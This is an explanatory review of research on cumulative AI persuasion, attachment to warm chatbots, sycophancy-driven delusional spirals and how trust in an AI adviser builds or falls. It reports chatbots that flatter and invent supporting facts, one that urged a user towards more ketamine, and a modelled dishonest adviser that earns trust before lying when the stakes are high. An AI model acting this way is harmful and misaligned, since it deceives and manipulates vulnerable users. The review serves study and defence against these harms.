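A few weeks of daily conversation can make people sadder to say goodbye to an AI and more inclined to bring it their personal problems. There is much less evidence that the AI becomes better at changing their opinions, because most of the longer studies didn't try to persuade people of anything. Researchers don't seem to have run the most direct test, which would randomly assign people to have one, five or twenty persuasive conversations about the same issue.

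### How repeated effects could add up

Suppose each conversation moves someone's opinion by *e* points, and a share *r* of the total survives until the next one. Just after conversation number *n*, the total is:

total = *e* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

In the *Levers* experiments, one conversation moved opinions by about 10 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the effect remained a month later. Setting *e* to 10 and *r* to 0.4 therefore describes one conversation a month. The first conversation moves the person 10 points. Four of those points remain after a month, and the second conversation brings the total to 14. The total levels off at 10 / 0.6, or about 17 points, when each conversation only replaces the 10 points lost since the last one. Just before each conversation, the person is less than 7 points from where they started.

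The total looks very different if some conversations are stronger than others:

| Conversations so far | Each adds 10 points | Each adds half as much as the last | Each adds 10% more than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.1 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 37.1 |

The halving column shows the total for an AI that uses its best arguments first and then has only weaker ones left. That total is highest after the first conversation. If each conversation adds a fraction *q* of what the previous one added, the second raises the total only when *q* + *r* is greater than 1. With 40% surviving (*r* = 0.4), the second conversation would have to be more than 60% as effective as the first to raise the total.

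Running out of new arguments may limit an AI's influence less than that, because old ones can work again. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that people tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have heard it before. By repeating old arguments, an AI might restore the effect that had faded since the last conversation, which would keep the total near 10 points instead of letting it fall to zero.

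In the last column, growing trust makes each conversation a little more effective than the one before. Trust could also make the effect last longer. If 60% of it remained after each month instead of 40%, the total would level off at 25 points.

More frequent conversations leave less time for the effect to fade between them. If opinions drifted back at a steady rate, with 40% of the effect left after a month, about 81% would be left after a week, and the total effect of weekly conversations would level off at 52 points. With daily conversations, it would level off at more than 300 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. An AI that talks to someone every day must therefore run short of arguments, or the person's opinion must have little room left to shift, long before the effect reaches that level.

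Opinions probably don't drift back at a steady rate either. At that rate, almost none of the effect would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found about 15% remaining in their comparison of AI with expert humans. Perhaps part of the effect fades quickly and part hardly fades at all. If each conversation moved someone's opinion by 10 points and 1.5 of those were permanent, twelve monthly conversations would leave 18 permanent points and about 12 temporary ones, and the total would keep rising. Over a year, the size of the lasting part matters more than the size of the first day's effect, but researchers know much less about it.

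### Do opinions stop moving during a long conversation?

Long conversations give some idea of whether an AI's arguments run out. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), 403 people each wrote three turns while an AI argued for an assigned position. Their stated views moved towards the AI's side as the conversation went on, though more slowly on political topics, and three turns weren't enough to exhaust the effect.

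People seem to change their stance less often as an exchange goes on. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, asked 266 people to consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement, and others debated a chatbot that started from a very different position. Another AI checked each turn for a change of stance. The share of human turns with a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn, and changes were rare after turn 20.

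This may be because the AI runs out of persuasive things to say, or because the people still arguing at turn 20 were the most stubborn from the start. The turn-by-turn labels count movement in either direction, so they don't measure persuasion towards the chatbot's side. By the end, people who had debated a chatbot had changed their ratings only slightly more than people who had read a statement. The difference was 0.12 points on a five-point scale, or 0.18 if the chatbot had information about them, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

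The chatbots' positions shifted much further, by 1.2 points more than in the comparison group, or nearly 1.5 points with personal information, mostly towards the user's view. Participants noticed some of this shift but underestimated it. If an AI gives way like this in every conversation, talking to the same person again won't make it more persuasive, because it will have stopped arguing for its side. A company or campaign would have to instruct or train it to hold its position.

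### Studies that repeated the conversation

The longest series of debates with the same AI on the same topic comes from *Talk2AI*, an Italian study by Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026). In it, 770 adults had four weekly conversations of ten turns each about climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. After every session, people rated from 1 to 100 how far the conversation had changed their views and how firmly they held their original arguments. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

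The paper presents data for others to analyse and does not estimate how persuasion changed from week to week. Such an estimate would be hard to interpret. Carrillo and colleagues report that the model was instructed to point out fallacies and stay on the subject, not to argue for a particular position. The ratings therefore record how much people felt they had changed their minds, not whether they moved toward a view the AI was promoting. The study also had no control group that skipped the conversations, and the 770 participants were those who finished everything, out of 2,644 who registered. The data could still show whether people report less change in the fourth week than in the first, as they should if the AI runs out of arguments.

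In the misinformation study by Rani and colleagues, the AI did argue for a particular view, the correct answer. In three sessions two weeks apart, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed them with the AI, which tried to correct any mistakes. The conversations raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the first session, 15 in the second and 26 in the third. There is no clear trend, and with so few people the differences between sessions could easily be due to chance.

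Because every session used new headlines, the study couldn't show whether effects on one belief add up. It is better evidence on whether the effect of each conversation, *e* in the formula, shrinks as people get used to an AI. The effect didn't shrink over three sessions. But the researchers had removed the headlines that their AI got wrong, so participants had good reason to keep accepting its corrections, whereas an AI that argues for a political position doesn't have a correct answer to offer each time.

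The same people became worse at judging new headlines alone. Right after talking to the AI, their unassisted accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more of the fake ones. At the start of each session, before any help, the decline was only 6.8 points and could have been chance. Tiredness at the end of a 40-minute session may explain part of the larger drop. Everyone used the AI, so there is also no comparison group to rule out other causes. If the decline is real, repeated help could make people easier to mislead even if the conversations don't become more persuasive.

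In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether repeated persuasion would lead people to choose products with less packaging. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk with one of four speaking avatars or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, an ordinary woman, and simulations of Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson. People then chose between greener and conventional versions of four products in a simulated shop. Each avatar raised the number of greener choices by 0.4 to 0.6 out of four, while the text chatbot had no effect.

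About two months after the first conversation, 287 participants chose to return for another session with the same avatar. Before talking to it again, those in the beluga group made 0.66 more green choices than people who had never had a conversation, compared with 0.49 more on the first day. No other group was reliably ahead, and none of the avatars had a detectable effect on environmental attitudes by then.

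The rise from 0.49 to 0.66 is only weak evidence that the influence accumulated, because the interval around the later figure runs from 0.2 to 1.1 and only half of the participants came back. A software fault also left usable records of the middle session for only 142 people, so the researchers couldn't separate that session's effect from what remained of the first session's. A final conversation had no detectable further effect, but by then half of the beluga group were already choosing all four green products, so those participants' scores couldn't rise.

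People who never talked to an avatar also made greener choices over time. The average among those who returned rose from 1.98 before the first session to 2.71 two months later, perhaps because they had worked out what the task was about. Repeated sessions make such changes more likely because people get more practice with the questions.

A better test would measure behaviour outside a survey, such as exercise. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, found that more empathetic versions of a coaching chatbot were associated with larger increases in daily steps over six weeks, but only 13 people took part.

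### A month with a warm or a cold AI

The best experiment on how repeated contact affects people's relationship with an AI measured attachment rather than persuasion. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created five versions of the model by adjusting its internal activity directly, which gave them finer control than written instructions would have. The versions ranged from cold and formal to relationship-seeking, meaning that the model showed warmth, disclosed things about itself and signalled interest in a bond with the user.

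Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional subjects or British policy, with a model that could or couldn't use their earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first conversation, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warmer models and partly because they had come to like the colder ones. They never found the warmer models more helpful.

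Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with warmer models said they felt 6 points sadder when the conversations ended and 10 points more understood than people with colder models. They were also slightly more willing to rely on the AI and tell it personal things. Sadness about the conversations ending rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, but their sense of being understood fell. At the end, people with warmer models also wanted AI companionship in future 6 points more.

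In all of these results, moderately warm models had more effect than the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the warmth that produced the most attachment.

To check these answers against behaviour, the researchers let people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Overall, 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it once. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the long or short study.

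Attachment may increase the number of conversations more than the effect of each one. People who talked to warm models wanted to come back, but they didn't find the advice more useful, and the models' appeal was fading. An AI that people keep returning to has more chances to influence them, even if it is no more persuasive on any one day. The reliance measure included acting on the AI's advice, which is a form of influence, but warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points, and nobody had chosen the advice to change a particular opinion.

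The one belief that did change was that AI really is conscious or has feelings. After a month, people with warm models were 4.9 points more inclined to hold it. Among people who had one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and could have been chance. The researchers hadn't told the model to argue for this belief, but the warm versions expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences.

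This is the closest the experiment comes to showing that influence grows with repetition, but the two groups also differed in timing. People in the long study had talked to the AI within the last few days, while the short group had their only conversation a month earlier. That conversation might have had a larger effect at first that had mostly faded. Asking the short group the same questions right after they talked to the AI would help separate the two explanations.

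Memory of earlier chats made little difference. People noticed it, rating how much the AI remembered at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 when it had no access to their history. But memory had no effect on how engaging or helpful they found the AI, or on their well-being. It shifted their ratings of the AI 3 points from tool towards friend and raised their ratings of how conscious it seemed by 4.5 points. Warm models may have made real memory less noticeable, because people thought these models were more personalised even without memory.

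### Closeness, advice and a preference for AI

A shorter study by Google DeepMind researchers had a similar result. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed personal relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. How competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated exposure. Personalisation had less effect on these views, but it did affect how much people disclosed and how they responded to advice.

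This study also measured closeness, reliance and disclosure, not persuasion towards a chosen view. The researchers randomly assigned personalisation but not exposure, since everyone had five sessions. Their finding about exposure therefore depends on how ratings changed over the week, and people may have become more positive because they had got used to the task. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the British experiment, in which people felt less understood as the weeks passed. Perhaps people warm to an AI during the first few days and then tire of it, but the two studies used different models, subjects and questions.

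Regular personal conversations with an AI can also change whom people want to talk to next. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a 28-day study with OpenAI, analysed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Before and after the study, they said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human.

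| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The preference for AI grew by about 13 points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group, and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the groups' different starting levels. Something about discussing personal matters therefore explains the change, not daily use alone. Not all of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished the study, so it is less clear how well the result applies to people who wouldn't keep up a daily routine.

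The study also doesn't show that the preference builds up gradually, because the researchers measured it only at the start and end. In two of their other experiments, people discussed an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. That gap is larger than the one after 28 days, although the questions and comparison groups were different. Most of the change could plausibly happen in the first conversation, with later ones only maintaining it.

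Shi and colleagues measured a preference for AI as a listener, which nobody had instructed the AI to create. Someone who would rather discuss a divorce with ChatGPT may still reject its opinion on taxes. The preference matters for persuasion mainly because people bring the AI decisions they would otherwise have discussed with a friend.

### Does an AI replace other people?

Friends may object when they hear a bad idea, so people who talk to an AI instead of their friends could become easier for it to influence, even if the AI gets no better at persuading. There is growing evidence that AI use reduces contact with other people, but the studies measure loneliness, well-being and social life, not persuasion.

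The strongest of these studies, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI for either two weeks or one day, chosen at random. The longer break made people less lonely and increased their contact with others. Participants had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks and information, so the AI may have been replacing small requests for help, such as asking a colleague how to do something. The experiment included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it may have missed those who depended on it most.

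People who use AI as a companion show a similar pattern over a longer period, but the evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less interaction with other people appeared to explain the link. But the loneliness may come first, as when someone turns to a companion because their friends have moved away. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't return, and although the study adjusted for this, it has no data on how their lives had changed.

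Talking to a companion can also relieve loneliness over periods of up to a week, according to experiments reviewed in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In another study the review covers, daily texting with an AI helped less than daily texting with a randomly assigned person, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. Each conversation could therefore make someone feel less lonely that evening while the habit leaves them with less human company.

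### When user and chatbot reinforce each other

Some people have become convinced of outlandish ideas after weeks of talking to a chatbot, a pattern researchers call delusional spiralling. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Torres had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, which collects such reports, had documented almost 300 cases. The paper also cites reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

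Nobody seems to have chosen these beliefs for the users in advance. The usual explanation is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns more confident and with a stronger version, which the chatbot also supports.

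Chandra and colleagues turned this loop into a mathematical model. The simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, and each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states one of the two claims. The more strongly she believes a claim, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
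3. An impartial reply reports one of these facts at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the claim the user has just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
4. The user adjusts her belief by the standard rules of probability, on the assumption that the reply was honest and impartial.

Each reply that supports the false claim multiplies the user's odds on it by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. One such reply raises her belief in the claim from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. She is now more likely to state the false claim in the next round, and a sycophantic chatbot will then support it again. Once the replies supporting the claim outnumber those against it by twelve, she is over 99% sure of it.

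The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users reached 99% confidence in the false claim. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, more users became that confident than with an impartial chatbot. The researchers cite an estimate that 50% to 70% of leading models' replies are sycophantic. Chatbots that made up facts at random led fewer users to that level of confidence than chatbots that made up facts to agree with the user, so false information alone doesn't explain the result.

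Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. If the chatbot is always sycophantic and the user states the false claim, at least one of its two facts will support that claim 64% of the time. If she states the true claim, the chatbot reports a fact supporting the false one only when both facts support it, which happens 16% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% confident in the false claim, the next fact she hears is more likely to support it than to contradict it.

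In another version of the model, the user is warned that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how much. She spirals less often but is still vulnerable. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a major mathematical discovery, came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept talking to them for a time.

The model shows that an agreeable chatbot could mislead even a perfectly logical person who wrongly trusts it, but not how often this happens. The simulated user never forgets a reply, checks another source or asks a friend, and the chatbot never runs out of new facts. In the earlier formula, *r* is 1 and *e* never shrinks through repetition, which makes spirals much easier. Real users may also notice that their chatbot keeps repeating the same point.

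Sycophancy is also a poor way to spread a particular opinion. The chatbot in the model supports whichever claim the user states, so it makes some people surer of the truth and others surer of the falsehood. To use the loop for persuasion, someone would need users who already leaned towards the opinion, or a chatbot that agreed selectively. The selective chatbot is more worrying because it might never appear to argue. It could warmly support users when they moved towards its position and change the subject when they moved away. None of the studies described here tested a chatbot like this.

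*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) uses a different model, borrowed from physics, and also finds that feedback can entrench a belief. A user's initial leaning strengthens itself only above a critical level of sycophancy, where the user can settle into either of two opposing views. Strong, genuine evidence from outside can still reverse a false belief. If that is right, losing touch with friends and family, the people most likely to provide such evidence, would be especially dangerous for someone in a spiral.

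### What the reported cases can and can't prove

The reported cases are good evidence that chatbots have encouraged some people's delusions, but poor evidence of how often chatbots cause them. These people were not randomly assigned to long conversations, and starting to lose touch with reality may itself lead someone to stay up all night talking to a chatbot. The conversations would then grow longer as the delusion grew stronger, even if the chatbot had no effect.

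Simple counts of cases are hard to interpret because so many people use chatbots. Suppose 500 million people use them and one in 10,000 would develop a serious delusion in a given year even without them. That would be 50,000 people, many of whom would probably discuss the delusion with a chatbot. A few hundred reported cases could all come from this group. But most cases never reach a journalist or a support group, so chatbots could also be causing or worsening far more than 300.

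Details within a case can help show what the chatbot contributed. If a man has no history of illness and a chatbot tells him to take more of a drug, the advice plainly made things worse, whatever started the delusion. Full transcripts are better because they show whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea and what happened after each of them agreed with it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) use such transcripts to study delusional spirals in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. To estimate the risk, researchers would also need transcripts from people who talked to the same chatbot just as much, raised similar suspicions and came to no harm.

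## How does trust earned over time change what people accept?

People follow an AI's advice more readily after seeing it proved right, but in the best experiments on this, someone else had to tell them it was right. Without that confirmation, they followed an AI that had been wrong every time about as often as one that had been right every time. Evidence that liking an AI makes it more persuasive is much weaker.

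### Checking the speaker and checking the claim

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people constantly check what others tell them for signs that it may be false. Speakers' interests rarely match their listeners' exactly, so if listeners believed everything, speakers would often gain by misleading them. People can be vigilant and still trust each other a lot. The paper compares this to walking down a busy street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them partly because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else.

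People decide what to accept partly by checking whether the source is competent and well-meaning. A mechanic may know what is wrong with your car but still have a reason to recommend a repair you don't need. Judging each source by topic and circumstances takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. They also consider whether the source has been right before, and even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been.

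People also check what a source says against the beliefs that come to mind as they take it in. If a trusted source contradicts something they firmly believe, they have to give up either the belief or some of their trust. The psychologist Hugo Mercier argues in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) that this checking leads people to reject messages that clash with what they already think.

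A speaker with little credibility can get past these checks by offering reasons that listeners can evaluate themselves. An unfamiliar chatbot may change opinions this way in a single conversation. But many of its reasons are facts and figures that the listener can't verify on the spot, so accepting them still takes some trust in the source.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that people should evaluate what a language model says instead of judging it as a source, because it gives them almost nothing real to judge. People tend to judge the source when they can't evaluate the content, and with an AI they end up judging a persona they have partly imagined. The paper's advice is hard to follow for someone who asked the AI because they didn't know the subject. It also overlooks the AI's record of right and wrong answers, which people can judge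 if they find out which answers were right.

### Building credibility and spending it

An adviser's record is less informative if the adviser has a reason to behave well for now. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are unknown. The adviser can prove reliable only through actions, such as repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A dishonest adviser can do the same by telling the truth when little is at stake and lying only when a decision matters. If the target then discovers the lie, the adviser loses credibility and can't deceive them this way again.

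Suppose the target thinks there is a 60% chance that an adviser is honest. An honest adviser always tells the truth, and a dishonest one tells it a share *t* of the time. After *n* true answers, the target should believe the adviser is honest with probability:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × *t*^*n*)

If a dishonest adviser would tell the truth 80% of the time, five true answers raise the probability from 60% to about 82%. The increase depends heavily on how well a dishonest adviser imitates an honest one:

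| How often a dishonest adviser tells the truth | Belief in honesty after 5 true answers | After 20 true answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 95% | 66% | 81% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, the adviser is waiting for one big opportunity and never lies before it, so the target can learn nothing about the adviser's motives from a perfect record.

The right amount of trust also depends on the question. After five true answers in the 80% case, the chance that the next routine answer is true is about 96%, because even a dishonest adviser would usually tell the truth. On a question where a dishonest adviser would certainly lie, the chance is only 82%. A target who relies on a general impression that the adviser is nearly always right will trust it too much when the stakes are highest.

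A wrong answer should lower trust in an adviser more than a correct answer raises it. If honest advisers are wrong 5% of the time and dishonest ones 20% of the time, five correct answers raise belief that an adviser is honest from 60% to 78%. One wrong answer then lowers it to 47%, and it takes about eight more correct answers to get back to 78%.

### What stops an adviser from cashing in

An adviser who expects to be useful for years has a lot to lose from a lie. If future trust is worth *v* per conversation, the chance of another conversation after each one is *d*, and the chance that the target discovers the lie is *c*, then lying pays roughly when:

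gain from the lie > *c* × *v* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

With *v* at £10 and *d* at 90%, future trust is worth £90 to the adviser. If the adviser is certain to be caught, a lie is worthwhile only if it gains more than £90. If targets discover only one lie in ten, that threshold falls to £9.

The threshold for deception also falls when the relationship is about to end. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) studies leaders who know more about an investment than their followers and often benefit more from it. In theory, such leaders avoid misleading their followers until the last few rounds, when they have little reason left to protect their followers' trust. A campaign's chatbot is in that position the week before an election. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant has more to lose, because one user who exposes a lie can damage its reputation with millions of others.

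Targets can protect themselves by keeping the stakes low. Atakan and colleagues (2020) give the example of an investor who decides how much to save before asking an adviser where to invest it. But sometimes the adviser sets the stakes, for instance by controlling which investments are available. An assistant that people consult about everything has a similar advantage. It can be accurate about recipes and spreadsheets for months before someone asks a question that its owner wants answered a particular way.

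Most of these protections depend on the target finding out about the lie. If a program doesn't run, its user knows within seconds that the AI was wrong. Bad career advice may take years to show, and even then the problem could have another cause. Many political questions never get a definitive answer. When *c* is close to zero, the value of future trust hardly restrains an adviser, and the same lie can work repeatedly.

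A rival adviser, such as a friend or another company's AI, helps even when nobody can check the answer directly. If the two advisers disagree, the target knows that one of them is wrong, though not which one. But rivals trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

In ordinary conversations, people question AI answers fairly often, but the answers rarely link to a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 user replies to AI answers that contained something checkable. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies, though someone who asks the AI "Are you sure?" is relying on the same source for the answer and the check. About 32% of the answers referred to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% included a web address. The records don't show what people looked up elsewhere, so they probably understate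 how often people check.

### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much an AI's record matters when people can find out whether it was right and when they can't. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on science, logic and probability. One asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The researchers controlled how often the adviser argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

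The first two experiments used a fifth question on which participants were unsure. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% adopted the AI's final answer if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

The third experiment was a harder test for the AI. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The fifth question was the one each student had been most confident about and had answered correctly, so the AI had to talk them into a wrong answer. Some students saw a one-line hint from the AI instead of having a conversation.

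| Students who switched to the AI's wrong answer | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, neither gap between the two columns is distinguishable from zero. With feedback, four right answers made the AI credible enough to talk two-thirds of students out of something they knew. This resembles Sobel's dishonest adviser, except that the final question was no more important than the others.

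Students who got no feedback still resisted many false claims. In the third experiment's first four conversations, the AI won over 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer, and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet after resisting a false claim, students trusted the AI no less on the next question. They seem to have judged its claims without changing their view of the AI as a source. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

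Participants were sometimes better at judging whether the AI was right than at deciding whether to follow it. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong AI as wrong more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally.

People need some knowledge of a subject to check what an AI says about it. Across the four experiments, when the AI argued for the truth, it had an advantage of about 17 percentage points against people who were 90% confident and about one point against people who were 50% confident. Since people mostly ask an AI about things they don't know, they will often be in the less confident group.

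Even with feedback, participants couldn't tell why the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations for the always-wrong AI, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The researchers had in fact told it to argue for the wrong answers. The reason for the errors matters because an adviser that is ignorant about physics may still be reliable on cooking, while one that misleads people on purpose could do so on any subject where it has something to gain.

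These were short conversations in a single session, and participants earned nothing for correct answers. People might learn more about an AI's reliability over months of use, particularly where mistakes cost them money. But the results suggest that repeated use alone isn't enough to teach people how reliable an AI is.

### Is trust gained, or only lost?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI mostly starts high and falls when people learn of mistakes. In their fourth experiment, which used a newer model and adults recruited online, the AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation. After four confirmed correct answers, it won 90%, an increase that could be due to chance.

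That comparison understates the gain, because the AI argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false answers, a good record raised success from 74% to 90%. They hadn't planned this analysis, and the gain was less certain with a different baseline.

The third experiment also suggests that seeing that an AI has been right before can make it more persuasive. Among students whose AI had always been right, 67% switched to the wrong answer with feedback and 38% without it. With around 50 people in each group, the margin of error on that 29-point gap is about 19 points. Feedback also showed students that two of their own four confident answers had been wrong, which could have made them doubt themselves. But students with an always-wrong AI learned the same thing about themselves and became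 harder to persuade, so self-doubt can't be the whole explanation.

A confirmed record of being right therefore probably adds little when people are unsure and would follow the AI anyway. It may add much more when the AI contradicts something they firmly believe. The second case matters more for political persuasion, but in politics people rarely get feedback that shows whether the AI was right.

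### Warning people about the AI's motives

If people judge a source by its motives as well as its competence, telling them about the motives should make them harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In the study, 3,208 Americans talked to an AI about housing policy or one of 15 other political topics. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that developers or others can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

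The warning cut attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no clear additional effect. Average trust in generative AI fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance. People seem to have become warier of this conversation without deciding that AI in general was unreliable.

The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than 48%. The study had no neutral conversations, and the AI argued against nearly everyone with a clear opinion. Some of those opinions would have drifted towards the middle anyway, and a warning wouldn't prevent that drift. But someone who has just read about manipulative AI may not want to admit that an AI changed their mind. A follow-up weeks later would help show whether the warning protected people's opinions or only affected what they reported.

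Labels and a warning had much less effect in the book-shopping experiment, perhaps because shoppers with no favourite had little reason to resist a recommendation, whereas a voter who already has an opinion can keep it.

We also don't know whether warned people reject only weak arguments or all arguments. If a warning makes them ignore accurate information about a vaccine as readily as propaganda, it protects them from being misled but also makes them harder to inform. Testing warnings before both accurate and misleading conversations would show which arguments people reject.

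### Knowing that the persuader is an AI

Learning that a message comes from an AI seems to matter less than learning that it is trying to persuade. In the experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, the labels didn't make AI-written messages less persuasive. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, nobody told participants whether their adviser was an AI, but 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly. The AI still won 83% of its conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers. Participants with human advisers split about evenly on whether they were talking to an AI, and their guesses made no clear difference to whether they were persuaded.

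People object to AI campaigning in principle. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign opposing their position on an issue they cared about had contacted them. Participants were told they would talk to either a person or a chatbot, and that the aim was either to inform or to persuade.

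| Difference on a 7-point scale (US / UK) | Chatbot instead of person | Persuading instead of informing |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |

Using a chatbot made people think worse of the campaign but had no detectable effect on their willingness to talk to it. The researchers had expected people to object especially to persuasion by a chatbot, but found no sign of this. In Britain, using a chatbot did less damage when the campaign was already trying to persuade people.

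Nobody in this study had a conversation, so it doesn't show whether disclosure would have made the chatbot less persuasive. It suggests that disclosure could somewhat damage a campaign's reputation, which matters more to an organisation that will need the same voters' trust again.

### Being right and being liked

A person can trust an AI because it has been accurate, or like it because it is warm, and these could affect persuasion differently. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues helps separate the two because it included one-line hints, which have no personality and build no rapport. A confirmed record of accuracy still raised their success rate from 6% to 25%, so accuracy alone can make a source more persuasive. On a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, a good record helped more in conversations than in hints, but that difference was barely distinguishable from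 chance.

The evidence on liking is mostly correlational. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was among the conversational features that best predicted persuasion. If the AI flattered someone in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers controlled for features of the person's opening message, such as whether they disagreed. But flattery wasn't randomly assigned, and the AI may have flattered people more when they already seemed open to its view. The later model was still highly persuasive, though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the earlier model on the same questions.

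Other studies give little reason to expect a large effect from warmth. Flattery didn't predict opinion change in the spoken conversations about feminism, and good listening made people like canvassers more but didn't make the canvassers more persuasive. The month-long British experiment with warm and cold models didn't measure persuasion.

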